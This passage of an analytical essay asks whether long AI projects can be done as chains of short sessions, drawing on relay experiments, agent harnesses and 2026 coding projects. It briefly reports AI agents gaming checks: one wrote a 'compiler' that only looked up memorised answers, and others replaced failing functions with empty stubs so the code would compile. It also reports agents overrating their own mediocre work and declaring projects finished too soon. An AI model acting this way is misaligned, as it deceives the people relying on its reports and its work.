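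Kokotajlo's view also implied that training would take much less compute. He thought that Ajeya Cotra and others expected advanced AI to need extensive practice on long tasks, bringing training to about 10³⁶ computing operations. His own estimate was about 10²⁹, or ten million times fewer. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds inconclusive experimental evidence that longer tasks require proportionally more training. It also points out that developers can greatly reduce the compute needed by reusing what a model has already learned and by starting with easier tasks. This makes the higher estimate less convincing, but it does not establish that the remaining training would take as little compute as Kokotajlo thought.

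The best support for his side comes from Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026). In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, they varied the number of actions a task required while keeping the rules and the kind of reasoning the same. They used Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around to let one car out. Making the tasks longer was enough to make training unstable. The models had trouble finding successful sequences of actions, and it was harder to work out which actions had led to success or failure.

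Kim and colleagues reduced the number of decisions by letting the model combine several steps into one action and by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. In Rush Hour, for example, one action might slide a car three spaces instead of one. Both changes made training more stable and improved performance. Models trained with fewer decisions also did better on longer versions of the tasks, often without further training.

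Arithmetic helps explain why starting with short tasks works. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and is rewarded only when every step is right. It will earn a reward in one of 16 attempts at a four-step task, but in only one of 65,536 attempts at a 16-step task, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. If practice on short tasks raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will complete the 16-step task about 19% of the time, and training on that length becomes practical. *h1* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that lengthening tasks gradually requires exponentially fewer attempts than starting at full length. But the proof assumes that each additional step requires a skill that shorter tasks can't teach, so it is better evidence for working up to long tasks than for training only on short ones.

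Skill at short tasks doesn't always carry over to longer ones, either. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to complete four-step tasks perfectly but then completed only 25% of eight-step tasks and no 16-step ones. Its own earlier mistakes don't fully explain this, because even when the researchers gave it a correct history, it got only 69% of the later steps right in eight-step tasks and 50% in 16-step ones. At 69% per step, it would get four steps in a row right about 23% of the time, close to the 25% it achieved. Training at the longer lengths improved the results. The longer tasks also gave the model more accumulated material to handle, and a much larger model might generalise better, so this is only modest evidence against Kokotajlo.

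Developers still train on long tasks. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first learned from pieces of long work records, then practised with progressively longer time limits. This resembles Kokotajlo's recipe of training on short tasks, followed by some tuning on long ones. The agent did much better than strong competitors on very long tasks, but it is harder to say how much of the long practice was needed.

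On some tasks, short-term training teaches the wrong thing. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples in which systems that learn from records of past decisions fail no matter how much data they have, because the shortened goals leave out something that matters later. Similarly, a programmer who is rewarded only for finishing a shop's checkout might choose a database design that makes refunds almost impossible to add.

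Kim and colleagues' result is encouraging for long tasks that repeat the same kind of decision, such as a longer Sudoku, where the rules stay the same. Kokotajlo's claim has to cover longer tasks that differ in kind from short ones, including those where the solver needs an idea like colouring the grid. Practice at placing dominoes might never lead a model to that idea, even if it learns to place them reliably.

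### A test that could separate the explanations

Suppose a new model completes long projects that an older one couldn't. It may have become better at dividing them, or it may no longer need to. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by mixing the two models and keeping the budget and the final checks the same:

| Test | Result if the new model splits better | Result if it no longer needs splits |
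|---|---|---|
| The old model does the pieces, following the new model's plan | Much better than with its own plan | Little change |
| The new model does the whole project in one session without a planner | Little better than the old model | Much better than the old model |
| The new model receives an expert's plan | Much better than without a plan | Little better than without a plan |

Both explanations could be partly true. A model without a planner might write its own list of subtasks, so researchers would need to read its working before concluding that it hadn't split the project. A plan that suits the new model might also contain pieces too large for the old one, so researchers would have to ask for pieces of a fixed size.

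An easy first test would be to remove the planner from OneDayAgent when it runs with weaker models. Zheng and colleagues ran the full scaffold with five models, whose scores ranged from 0.613 to 0.821, but they removed the planner only for GLM-5.2, the strongest. If the planner helped the weaker models much more, that would fit Kokotajlo's expectation that the need for outside splitting will pass. The test would also have to include tasks where the obvious split is a bad one, since a planner has little chance to help when the user has already listed the steps.

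## What is lost when one worker hands over to the next

Even with a good plan, each worker starts from whatever the previous one left behind. Suppose the programmer building the shop's checkout learns on Tuesday that the payment service sometimes reports the same sale twice. If the notes don't mention this, whoever takes over on Wednesday will have to discover it again, perhaps from a customer's complaint. Researchers studied such losses among people before AI developers had to deal with them in software.

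### Ten minutes each

Buck Shlegeris (2017) proposed a game that tests handovers directly. The first player receives a hard puzzle by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. Each new player does the same until one of them solves the puzzle. One of his puzzles is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. He didn't know how to solve it and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours.

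Ought ran a version of the game from September to November 2018. Workers in Ought's question-answering scheme saw only the sub-question they had to answer. Ought (2018) wanted to see how people would divide a problem without that rule, so every player in the relay could see the original puzzle, the program so far and a shared document of notes. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. Ought thought that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for each.

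The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. This poor result is weaker evidence against relays than it looks, because the average problem received only 72 minutes of work, about as much as one person might have needed. Most of the relays stopped before anyone could tell whether several times the normal labour would have been enough. The volunteers spent 12 hours per solution, or 8 to 36 times what one person would need, although much of that labour went into problems that nobody finished. Under the cap in Ryan Greenblatt's decomposed time horizon, 100 times the normal labour, a single problem could have had between 200 and 900 turns, compared with 41 in the longest relay.

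That relay failed because of one line of code. The players made substantial progress on a problem about numbers that contain every digit, but the program wrongly recorded each number's first digit as missing, and the mistake reached the last player uncorrected. The faulty line was in the shared program all along, but to find it, a player had to understand the problem, work out what the program was supposed to do and check the details in ten minutes.

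One player later described opening a ten-page document and spending a whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The volunteers soon started helping their successors by labelling notes so that others could skip them, crossing things out, and using some turns only to tidy the document and list what to do next.

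Better notes can also mislead. In a separate experiment on how people pass on strategies for using a tool, theories about why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that people who received a theory stopped experimenting too soon. Similarly, the shop's next programmer might trust a wrong theory about the duplicate sales and never look at the payment records.

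Ought considered the relay exploratory. The players had little practice, and nobody rigorously compared them with people working alone. Experienced teams might have done much better, particularly if they had agreed in advance how to keep notes.

### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which software engineering slides from Vanderbilt University call Brooks's law. Part of his reasoning was that newcomers need training. The rest was about communication. If every worker has to coordinate with every other, each of n workers has n − 1 colleagues, and counting each pair once gives

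$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links. Five workers have 10 links and 50 workers have 1,225, so a team ten times as large has over 120 times as many. If each pair needs half an hour a week, someone in the team of five spends two hours a week talking to colleagues. In the team of 50 she spends 24.5 hours, more than half of an ordinary working week.

In a relay, 50 workers need only 49 handovers, but the last worker may need something that any of the other 49 found out. If each worker adds one page of notes and reads every earlier page, the 50 workers read 1,225 pages in total, the same number as before.

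Suppose a page takes one minute to read and each shift lasts ten minutes. The first worker has ten minutes for new work, the second has nine after reading one page, and the eleventh has none after reading ten. The relay can therefore do at most 55 minutes of new work, however many people join it. If notes grow in proportion to shift length, the limit is always 5.5 shifts. For people who work eight hours each, that is 44 hours, far less than the 500-hour shop needs.

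These numbers are invented, but any relay in which the notes keep growing has such a limit. One way to avoid it is to keep shortening the notes, at the risk of deleting something a later worker needs. Another is to define each job so completely in advance that no worker needs to know much about anyone else's.

### Crowds that followed a script

Crowdsourcing websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk took the second approach. They let customers hire strangers for microtasks, such as labelling an image, that take a few seconds or minutes. A workflow, usually run by a program, splits a larger job into microtasks and combines the results. *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, a thesis from Stanford University, says that this method still could not handle web development and design. Such work requires deep knowledge of the subject, and its parts depend on one another too much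 for just anyone to do separately.

One remedy was to keep the planned handovers but hire experts and give them larger jobs. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, by Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, used software to manage a sequence of linked tasks, each with a defined result to pass on. These teams needed about half as much working time as teams that managed themselves. This is good evidence for the reduction claim when each piece is a professional's job and somebody has planned the sequence well, because the discussion saved by fixed handovers can outweigh the context lost.

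Fixed plans did worse when the work revealed something new. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine studied crowd teams that followed workflows to develop websites. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when they needed to. Suppose the person building an online shop's catalogue learns that shirts come in five sizes, each with its own stock. If another worker is following the workflow's instruction to store one stock number per product, both can finish their jobs as specified and the shop will still sell sizes it doesn't have.

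*Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workflow with roles, teams and a hierarchy, which people could adapt as they worked. Bernstein (2017) said in a talk that these groups achieved open-ended goals, such as product design, that crowds had been unable to reach before. He also quoted the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued that collaborative projects are limited less by their total size than by how well they divide, how big the pieces are and how much effort it takes to put them together.

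Flash organizations, in effect, solved the problem by letting strangers work more like colleagues. That brings back some of the communication Brooks worried about, although a hierarchy greatly reduces the number of links, and newcomers know roughly what to do from their roles. The success of flash organizations therefore supports only a modest version of the reduction claim, because the workers were not isolated from the rest of the project.

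AI developers have borrowed from this research. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviewed 107 papers to help designers apply crowdsourcing techniques to sequences of model calls. An AI scaffold with a fixed list of steps probably has the same weakness as a microtask workflow. An orchestrator that can rewrite its plan after a worker reports something unexpected is closer to a flash organization.

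### How a scaffold carries the work forward

ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, a summary of work Anthropic published in November 2025, compares a model's sessions to engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Without good records, the agents left features half finished, repeated earlier work or declared the project complete too soon.

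Anthropic's solution, described in *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, relies on a progress file and code repository that the first session sets up. Each later session makes a small amount of progress and then leaves an update for the next. Other developers use similar files. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a set-up with one file for the plan, another for notes on the work so far, and a third for rules the agents should keep following.

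Scaffolds now combine several methods, which lose different things:

| Method | What the model has to work from afterwards | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Progress file | Notes on what is finished and what comes next | Reasons and doubts that the last session didn't record |
| Version history | Every saved change to the code, with a short description | Ideas that the last session rejected before saving anything |
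| Compaction | A summary of the older conversation, followed by the recent part | Details that the summary left out |
| Context reset | An empty context window and a handover document | Anything that isn't in the document or the project's files |
| Subagent | A short report from a model that worked in a separate context window | The evidence and failed attempts behind the report |

Compaction shortens a session's history but lets the same session continue. A reset starts a new session from the handover document, so that document has to contain enough for the new session to continue the work. Glean's *The harness as the context manager* explains that subagents keep their work from filling up the orchestrator's context window.

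Every method except a complete record requires choosing what to keep before knowing what the later work will need. Anthropic warns that this choice is difficult to get right and may be irreversible. Its hosted service therefore keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window. A model can retrieve any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action. If a summary leaves out the duplicate sales, the model can still find them in the log, provided it has some reason to look.

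### The parts that newer models no longer needed

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), a post from March of that year, describes a more elaborate scaffold and what happened when its author removed parts of it. The scaffold had three agents:

1. A planner turned a request of a few sentences into a detailed product description. It left out most technical details, because a mistake in them would spread to all the later work.
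2. A generator built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished.
3. An evaluator used the running program as a customer would, reported faults and failed the sprint if the result fell below a set standard.

The agents communicated through files. For one sprint of a program for making video games, the agreement listed 27 separate criteria.

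The author gave this scaffold and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for the game maker. Nextpoint, a software company, cites costs of $9 for the single agent and $200 for the scaffold in its notes on the post. The single agent's screen looked plausible, but the characters in its game didn't respond to the controls. The author could play the scaffold's game, though he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump over.

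We can't tell from this comparison how much the handovers helped, because the scaffold also had a planner, an independent evaluator and over 20 times the budget, and the author reports only one run of each kind. A single agent that spent $200 testing and repairing its own program might also have produced a working game. The author had reason to doubt this, because he found that agents tended to praise their own work even when it was clearly mediocre, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator strict.

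By then Anthropic had dropped the context resets, since Opus 4.5 no longer hurried to finish as its context window filled. Compaction was enough to keep one session going through the whole build. In the November work, Opus 4.5 had failed with compaction alone, so the plan and the checks probably remained important without the resets.

The author then tried to simplify the scaffold drastically, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which part had mattered. He switched to removing one part at a time, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. With the new model, the sprints were unnecessary, and the evaluator needed to run only at the end of the build. He kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced a program with fewer features.

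He tested the simpler scaffold on a program for recording and mixing music. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for over two of those hours without dividing the job into sprints. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag sections of music along the timeline, for instance, and the record button changed appearance but didn't record anything.

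These results fit Daniel Kokotajlo's expectation that better models would need less of their work split up for them. The model is also taking over some decisions about what to keep. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6 answered 45.3% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and 61.6% when it could filter its tools' output before reading it. But a four-hour run is much shorter than a 500-hour project. The author expects better models to make some parts of a scaffold obsolete and others newly worthwhile, as developers attempt harder projects.

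### One model, two memories

A test in September 2026 shows much more clearly what can be lost in a handover. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's own methods of managing context, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and use compaction when the conversation gets long.

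Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. The difference was larger still when the model reasoned less before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
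| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

On the games that Astra solved both ways, it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast when it kept the reasoning.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced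 about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra later supported the finding.

The standard harness resembles a relay in which each player makes one move and leaves a note for the next. Astra wrote very good notes, in what ARC Prize describes as a compact shorthand that recorded objects, rules, coordinates and unfinished plans, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But the notes were a poor substitute for the reasoning that produced them. This is strong evidence that handing over after every action wastes a lot of work, at least while the worker is still learning how the task works.

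Sinha and colleagues found almost the opposite, that a model did better when it couldn't see its previous turns. But the model only had to keep a running total, so it lost nothing by starting fresh. A player who has just worked out what a lever does loses useful knowledge if she forgets it. A scaffold should probably hand over often during routine work and much less often while the model is working out something new.

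The result is weaker evidence about long tasks in general, because these games have fixed rules and definite goals, and none resembles months of work for a client. ARC Prize also changed two things at once by keeping the reasoning and adding compaction. OpenAI trains its models to work with both, so some of Astra's trouble with the standard harness may have come from the unfamiliar setup. The 99.9% score also doesn't mean that Astra handles all long material well. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor at reasoning over long texts.

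Astra scored almost perfectly with a harness that used compaction, which also gives the reduction claim some support. Compaction is itself a kind of handover, in which a summary replaces the older history. An agent might still complete a long task after many such handovers if they happened only occasionally and the summaries kept what mattered. ARC Prize could test this by clearing Astra's reasoning after every action, every ten actions and every hundred, and seeing how quickly its score recovered.

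### What nobody writes down

Greenblatt claims that AIs are better than people at taking in the written state of a project, and they are surely faster at it. A current model can read in seconds the ten-page document that took a volunteer's whole turn to read in Ought's relay. In the invented relay with ten-minute shifts, cutting the reading time from a minute to a second per page would raise the limit on new work from 55 minutes to about 50 hours.

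It is harder to say whether a model also understands the notes better, because Greenblatt's claim is an impression from his own work with AI agents. A version of Ought's relay could test it. Researchers could stop work on several programming problems halfway, give the same notes and code to people and to models, and count how many make a correct next step. They should write the problems themselves, since models have probably seen the ones on Project Euler. It would also be worth including the faulty line that 41 people failed to find, because those people already had everything they needed to find it.

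Astra's results suggest that writing the notes may now be a bigger problem than reading them. An AI has one advantage over an employee here, because a scaffold can store everything a model read, wrote and tried, while much of an employee's thinking leaves no record. A later session can search that log to find out, for example, why an earlier one rejected the obvious database design. This should make AI relays considerably better than human ones at work that consists mostly of text and code.

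Even a full log wouldn't pass on some things, such as the concepts Steven Byrnes formed on the lidar project. The log also contains only what reached the AI. If the shop's owner tells her staff over lunch that she plans to start selling abroad, the AI won't allow for foreign currencies in any session unless somebody mentions the plan to it.

The most useful record may also be one that people can't read. ARC Prize did not see the reasoning that the second harness preserved for Astra. Ought wanted workers to pass everything on in plain writing, partly so that people could follow and check it. If AI systems do long projects by preserving hidden reasoning, a person who reviews the work at a checkpoint will have to judge it from the notes and the results.

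## Large software projects that can be tested cheaply

Good tests make up for some of the information lost in handovers. If nobody wrote down that the payment service reports some sales twice, a failing test can still lead the next worker to the problem. The reduction claim should therefore be easiest to support on projects with such tests, and in 2026 AI systems finished several of these that would take people weeks or months. These successes support the claim only to the extent that the AI worked in pieces. It also matters who chose the pieces and how good the results are where the tests didn't cover them.

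### Rebuilding programs without their source code

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, tests whether an AI can rebuild 25 existing programs, including data tools, interpreters and cryptography software. The AI can run each original program on any input and see the output. It also gets documentation and some example tests, but no source code or internet access. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests.

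On average, the AI never sees about a third of these tests, so it can't pass by memorising the answers. On a different set of systems-programming tasks, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers. The gap between visible and hidden test scores on those tasks grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

The best-known MirrorCode result is for gotree, a program with about 16,000 lines of code and over 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even two weeks, or 80 working hours, is far longer than the 12-hour time horizon METR measured for the previous model, Opus 4.6. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command for editing dates, so they fell just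 short of MirrorCode's requirement that every test pass.

At the launch, the solve rates were 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. When a model failed, it usually still passed at least 90% of the tests.

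Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper on which programs were hardest. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run produced a perfect rebuild, and for four more, at least one run passed over 99% of the tests. Models struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

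Reports conflict on whether any model solved the largest programs. The Decoder reports that none did, but the paper, as Clark quotes it, counts some large programs as successes, including Apple's configuration language pkl, at 61,000 lines. The paper may be counting near-perfect versions as successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree. Epoch AI also cites a run on a large program that lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600, but as an example of the budget, not as a success.

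Epoch AI's current leaderboard excludes the small programs and limits each attempt to seven days, so its scores can't be compared with the launch scores.

The original code of these open-source programs was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have helped. That is reasonable, though a model could also benefit from training on many similar programs, which a screen for one program's code wouldn't necessarily detect.

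### One agent and no imposed split

Epoch AI used a simple scaffold in which a single agent could run commands, edit files and score its code against the visible tests any number of times. Compaction let the agent continue after its context window filled up. The scaffold had no planner or orchestrator, and nobody gave the agent a list of subtasks.

This limits what we can learn from MirrorCode about decomposition. Supporting even the weakest version of the reduction claim requires a project that an AI finished in pieces, but Opus 4.7 took on gotree as a single task. Its success fits the reduction claim no better than it fits Daniel Kokotajlo's prediction that models would stop needing people to split up their work.

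The agent may still have divided the work itself. Splitting it by gotree's separate commands would be an obvious way to do so, and every compaction was a kind of handover. A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that most programs in the benchmark are collections of standalone functions with little overall structure, so they break down into pieces small enough for models to manage. If so, MirrorCode supports reduction for programs of this kind but is weak evidence about programs with more complicated designs. Epoch AI points out that an agent without the source code can't translate it piece by piece and has to devise a structure for the whole program. Both points could be true, since a workable structure may be easy to devise for a program with 40 separate commands.

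A direct test would be to have Opus 4.7 rebuild gotree again, but clear its context every hour and leave it only the files. If it succeeded at a few times the original cost, the task would reduce to one-hour sessions. If it kept repeating earlier work, then working continuously for 14 hours provided something that the files couldn't replace.

### Why a similar benchmark found no successes

A month before MirrorCode's release, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model and eight others on a benchmark with almost the same design. Each model had to rebuild 200 programs, given a working copy of each program and its documentation. None passed all the tests for any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

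Size can't explain all 200 failures. Although some of these programs are very large, such as the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite, half have fewer than about 8,600 lines, roughly half the length of gotree, and the smallest has 212.

The two benchmarks differ in several other ways:

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the AI can use while working | About two-thirds of them, on average | None |
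| Limit on each attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs at the launch, and no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Cost for Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per task on average |
| Number of programs | 25 | 200 |

The limits probably mattered less than they seem to. In ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls per task and GPT 5.4 only 16, so most of their runs must have ended well before the limit of 1,000 steps. In many cases the models apparently stopped because they treated their programs as finished. In MirrorCode an agent can run the visible tests, and any failures show that its program is unfinished. A ProgramBench agent can compare its program with the original, but it has to come up with inputs that would reveal a difference.

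Doing more work was not enough on its own, either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475 calls per task, at an average cost of $27, but came close on fewer tasks than Opus 4.7.

The tasks may also be less fair. In an online discussion, one of MirrorCode's authors suspected that ProgramBench either hadn't drawn out the models' full abilities or had set tasks that were impossible under its rules. Another participant opened the FFmpeg task and found that its documentation mostly referred readers to a website, which the models couldn't visit, whereas the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. That rules out the most obvious unfairness, but a programmer can learn very little about how to decode a video from a list of FFmpeg's options.

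My interpretation of these differences is only a guess until someone runs an experiment that changes them one at a time, which would be cheap by the standards of the field.

Researchers could show Opus 4.7 two-thirds of ProgramBench's tests and change nothing else. If its results rose close to those on MirrorCode, the visible tests would explain most of the gap.

### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

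Anthropic's C compiler is better evidence about splitting long tasks, because it was built in short sessions. A compiler turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Opus 4.6 wrote one in February 2026. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. Even if all 16 copies had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted less than three hours.

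Each session started in a fresh container with no memory of the others. The agent read the progress files, chose a task and claimed it by writing a text file, so that no other agent would take the same one. When it finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and a new session began. There was no orchestrator, and the agents usually picked the next most obvious problem.

Carlini mainly contributed the tests. He collected high-quality test suites for compilers, wrote scripts to check whether the compiler could build well-known programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

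He also had to find a split that the agents had missed. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Building Linux, however, was one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that he knew to be reliable:

1. A script used GCC to compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest.
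2. If Linux then worked, the bug wasn't in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If it didn't, the script gave some of those files back to GCC, to narrow down where the bug was.
4. Since the agents had different files, they found different bugs and could work at the same time again.

This example shows how much a split can matter, although the split mainly let the agents work in parallel. One agent might have fixed the same bugs more slowly, one after another. The method also needs a finished compiler to compare with, and a team building a new kind of program would have no equivalent.

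The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it can't replace an ordinary compiler. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still unreliable, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini called the code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's standard. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, described it as a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes.

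A quick test helps only if a series of small repairs can lead to passing it. To start up on some processors, Linux needs a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes, and the new compiler's version was over 60. The agents could check the size instantly but never got it small enough, so they used GCC for that piece instead.

A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's post about large, easily tested projects was harsher, writing that the agents had done only the easy parts, had copied the harder ones among those, and had produced a compiler over 100,000 times slower than a real one. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic had been open about the limitations and that slowness was unsurprising in a compiler that doesn't optimise. He still thought the compiler represented roughly a year of one person's work, and that a full replacement for GCC would take far more than ten times as much. The commenter accepted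 that the agents had replaced at least a month of one person's work.

Greenblatt's reply is fair given what Anthropic claimed, but Carlini had asked the agents for an optimising compiler, and by that standard they failed at one of the hardest parts of the job. If the project still amounts to about a year of a programmer's work, each session did around an hour of it, and the project is the clearest case so far of a long task done as a chain of short ones.

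### Translating Bun

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate its 535,496 lines. The AI took 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once. Willison (2026) gives the cost as around $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner, like Carlini, was describing his own employer's product.

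Sumner did much more than write a request. He spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate each common Zig pattern into Rust, and read the resulting guide himself. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents that were supposed to fix compilation errors instead replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing.

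The Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks, were written in a different language from both the old and new versions, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

For the third check, two other copies of the model reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it and had to look for ways it could be wrong. In one case, the new code handed a block of memory to another library to close later, but freed the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it would have caused the kind of fault that Sumner was trying to get rid of.

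People use the new version of Bun, so there is more evidence of its quality beyond the tests than there is for the compiler. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June 17. Claude Code starts 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner reports that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* adds that the new version fixes 128 bugs. Programmers may find the code harder to work with than ordinary Rust, since Sumner deliberately kept it close to the original and left the tidying for later.

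But the work could mostly be split along the original program's existing files. Most Zig files became one Rust file each, and a worker could translate one without understanding the rest of Bun. The main exception was a set of files with circular dependencies, which Rust wouldn't allow once Sumner had divided the code into about 100 packages. Agents had to work out where that code should go before anyone could move it. Bun is therefore strong evidence that a project of a year or more can be done in short pieces when a good division already exists, but much weaker evidence that an AI could have found one.

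### What the work cost

The reduction claim also requires a tolerable cost. Dividing each bill by the estimated human labour gives a rough price for every hour of work the AI replaced, assuming a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year:

| Project | Estimated human labour | AI cost | Cost per human hour replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 80 to 680 hours | $251 | $0.37 to $3.14 |
| C compiler | 160 to 2,000 hours | $20,000 | $10 to $125 |
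| Bun | 6,000 hours | $165,000 | $27.50 |

The figure for Bun is based on an assumed team of three, because Sumner says only that the team would be small. The lower estimate for the compiler is the critic's one month, and at $125 an hour, using the AI would have saved little or no money. None of the figures includes the time that Carlini and Sumner spent on tests and supervision.

The two larger projects cost more per hour than gotree did. Overhead may grow with project size, but the three projects also used different models and scaffolds. The cost of every change to Bun, for example, included two reviewers as well as the agent that wrote it.

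### Greenblatt's own projects

Greenblatt ran two software projects himself and thought the AI had done 3 to 12 months of useful work in each. One program was close to matching or beating a large commercial product in some respects, but it fell short in others and had bugs and missing features. The other seemed impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code in both was poor, though he later found methods he thought would have made most of it acceptable.

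He spent one or two hours writing instructions on what to aim for, which measurements to use and how to set up the work, and reused much of this across projects. After that he occasionally had to remind the AI of its priorities, tell it to continue when it treated the work as finished, and ask it to clean up its code. He didn't name the programs, so others can't check the estimates.

He thinks current models need a scaffold that divides up the work, as his did, to perform well. Yet when he repeated the projects with different prompts and scaffold settings, the results were surprisingly similar. Perhaps the AI needs some way to split the work and keep going, but the details matter little. MirrorCode used a single agent, which suggests that a program like gotree may not require splitting the work.

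### The same agents with and without a loop

None of these projects compared a divided version of the work with an undivided one. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, came closer in September by taking three existing coding agents and running each of them alone and inside a loop. The loop has three roles, which the same model fills in separate sessions:

1. A planner reads the requirements and the latest test report, then chooses one limited addition to the program. The plan must repair known faults and also add something new, so that the project doesn't turn into endless small repairs.
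2. A developer writes the code and tests it along the way.
3. A tester, which can't rely on the developer's word that the work is finished, tries out the program and reports what works and what doesn't. The report goes to the planner for the next round, which continues from the same program.

After three rounds, all three agents scored higher than they had alone on all three benchmarks. They gained 17 to 22 points on GameCraft-Bench (building games), 19 to 29 on FrontierSWE (difficult programming and research tasks), and 6 to 17 on ProgramBench. With GPT-5.5, the FrontierSWE score kept rising over ten rounds, from 22% to 72.67%. The researchers added no special tools for these tests, so the improvement came from the loop.

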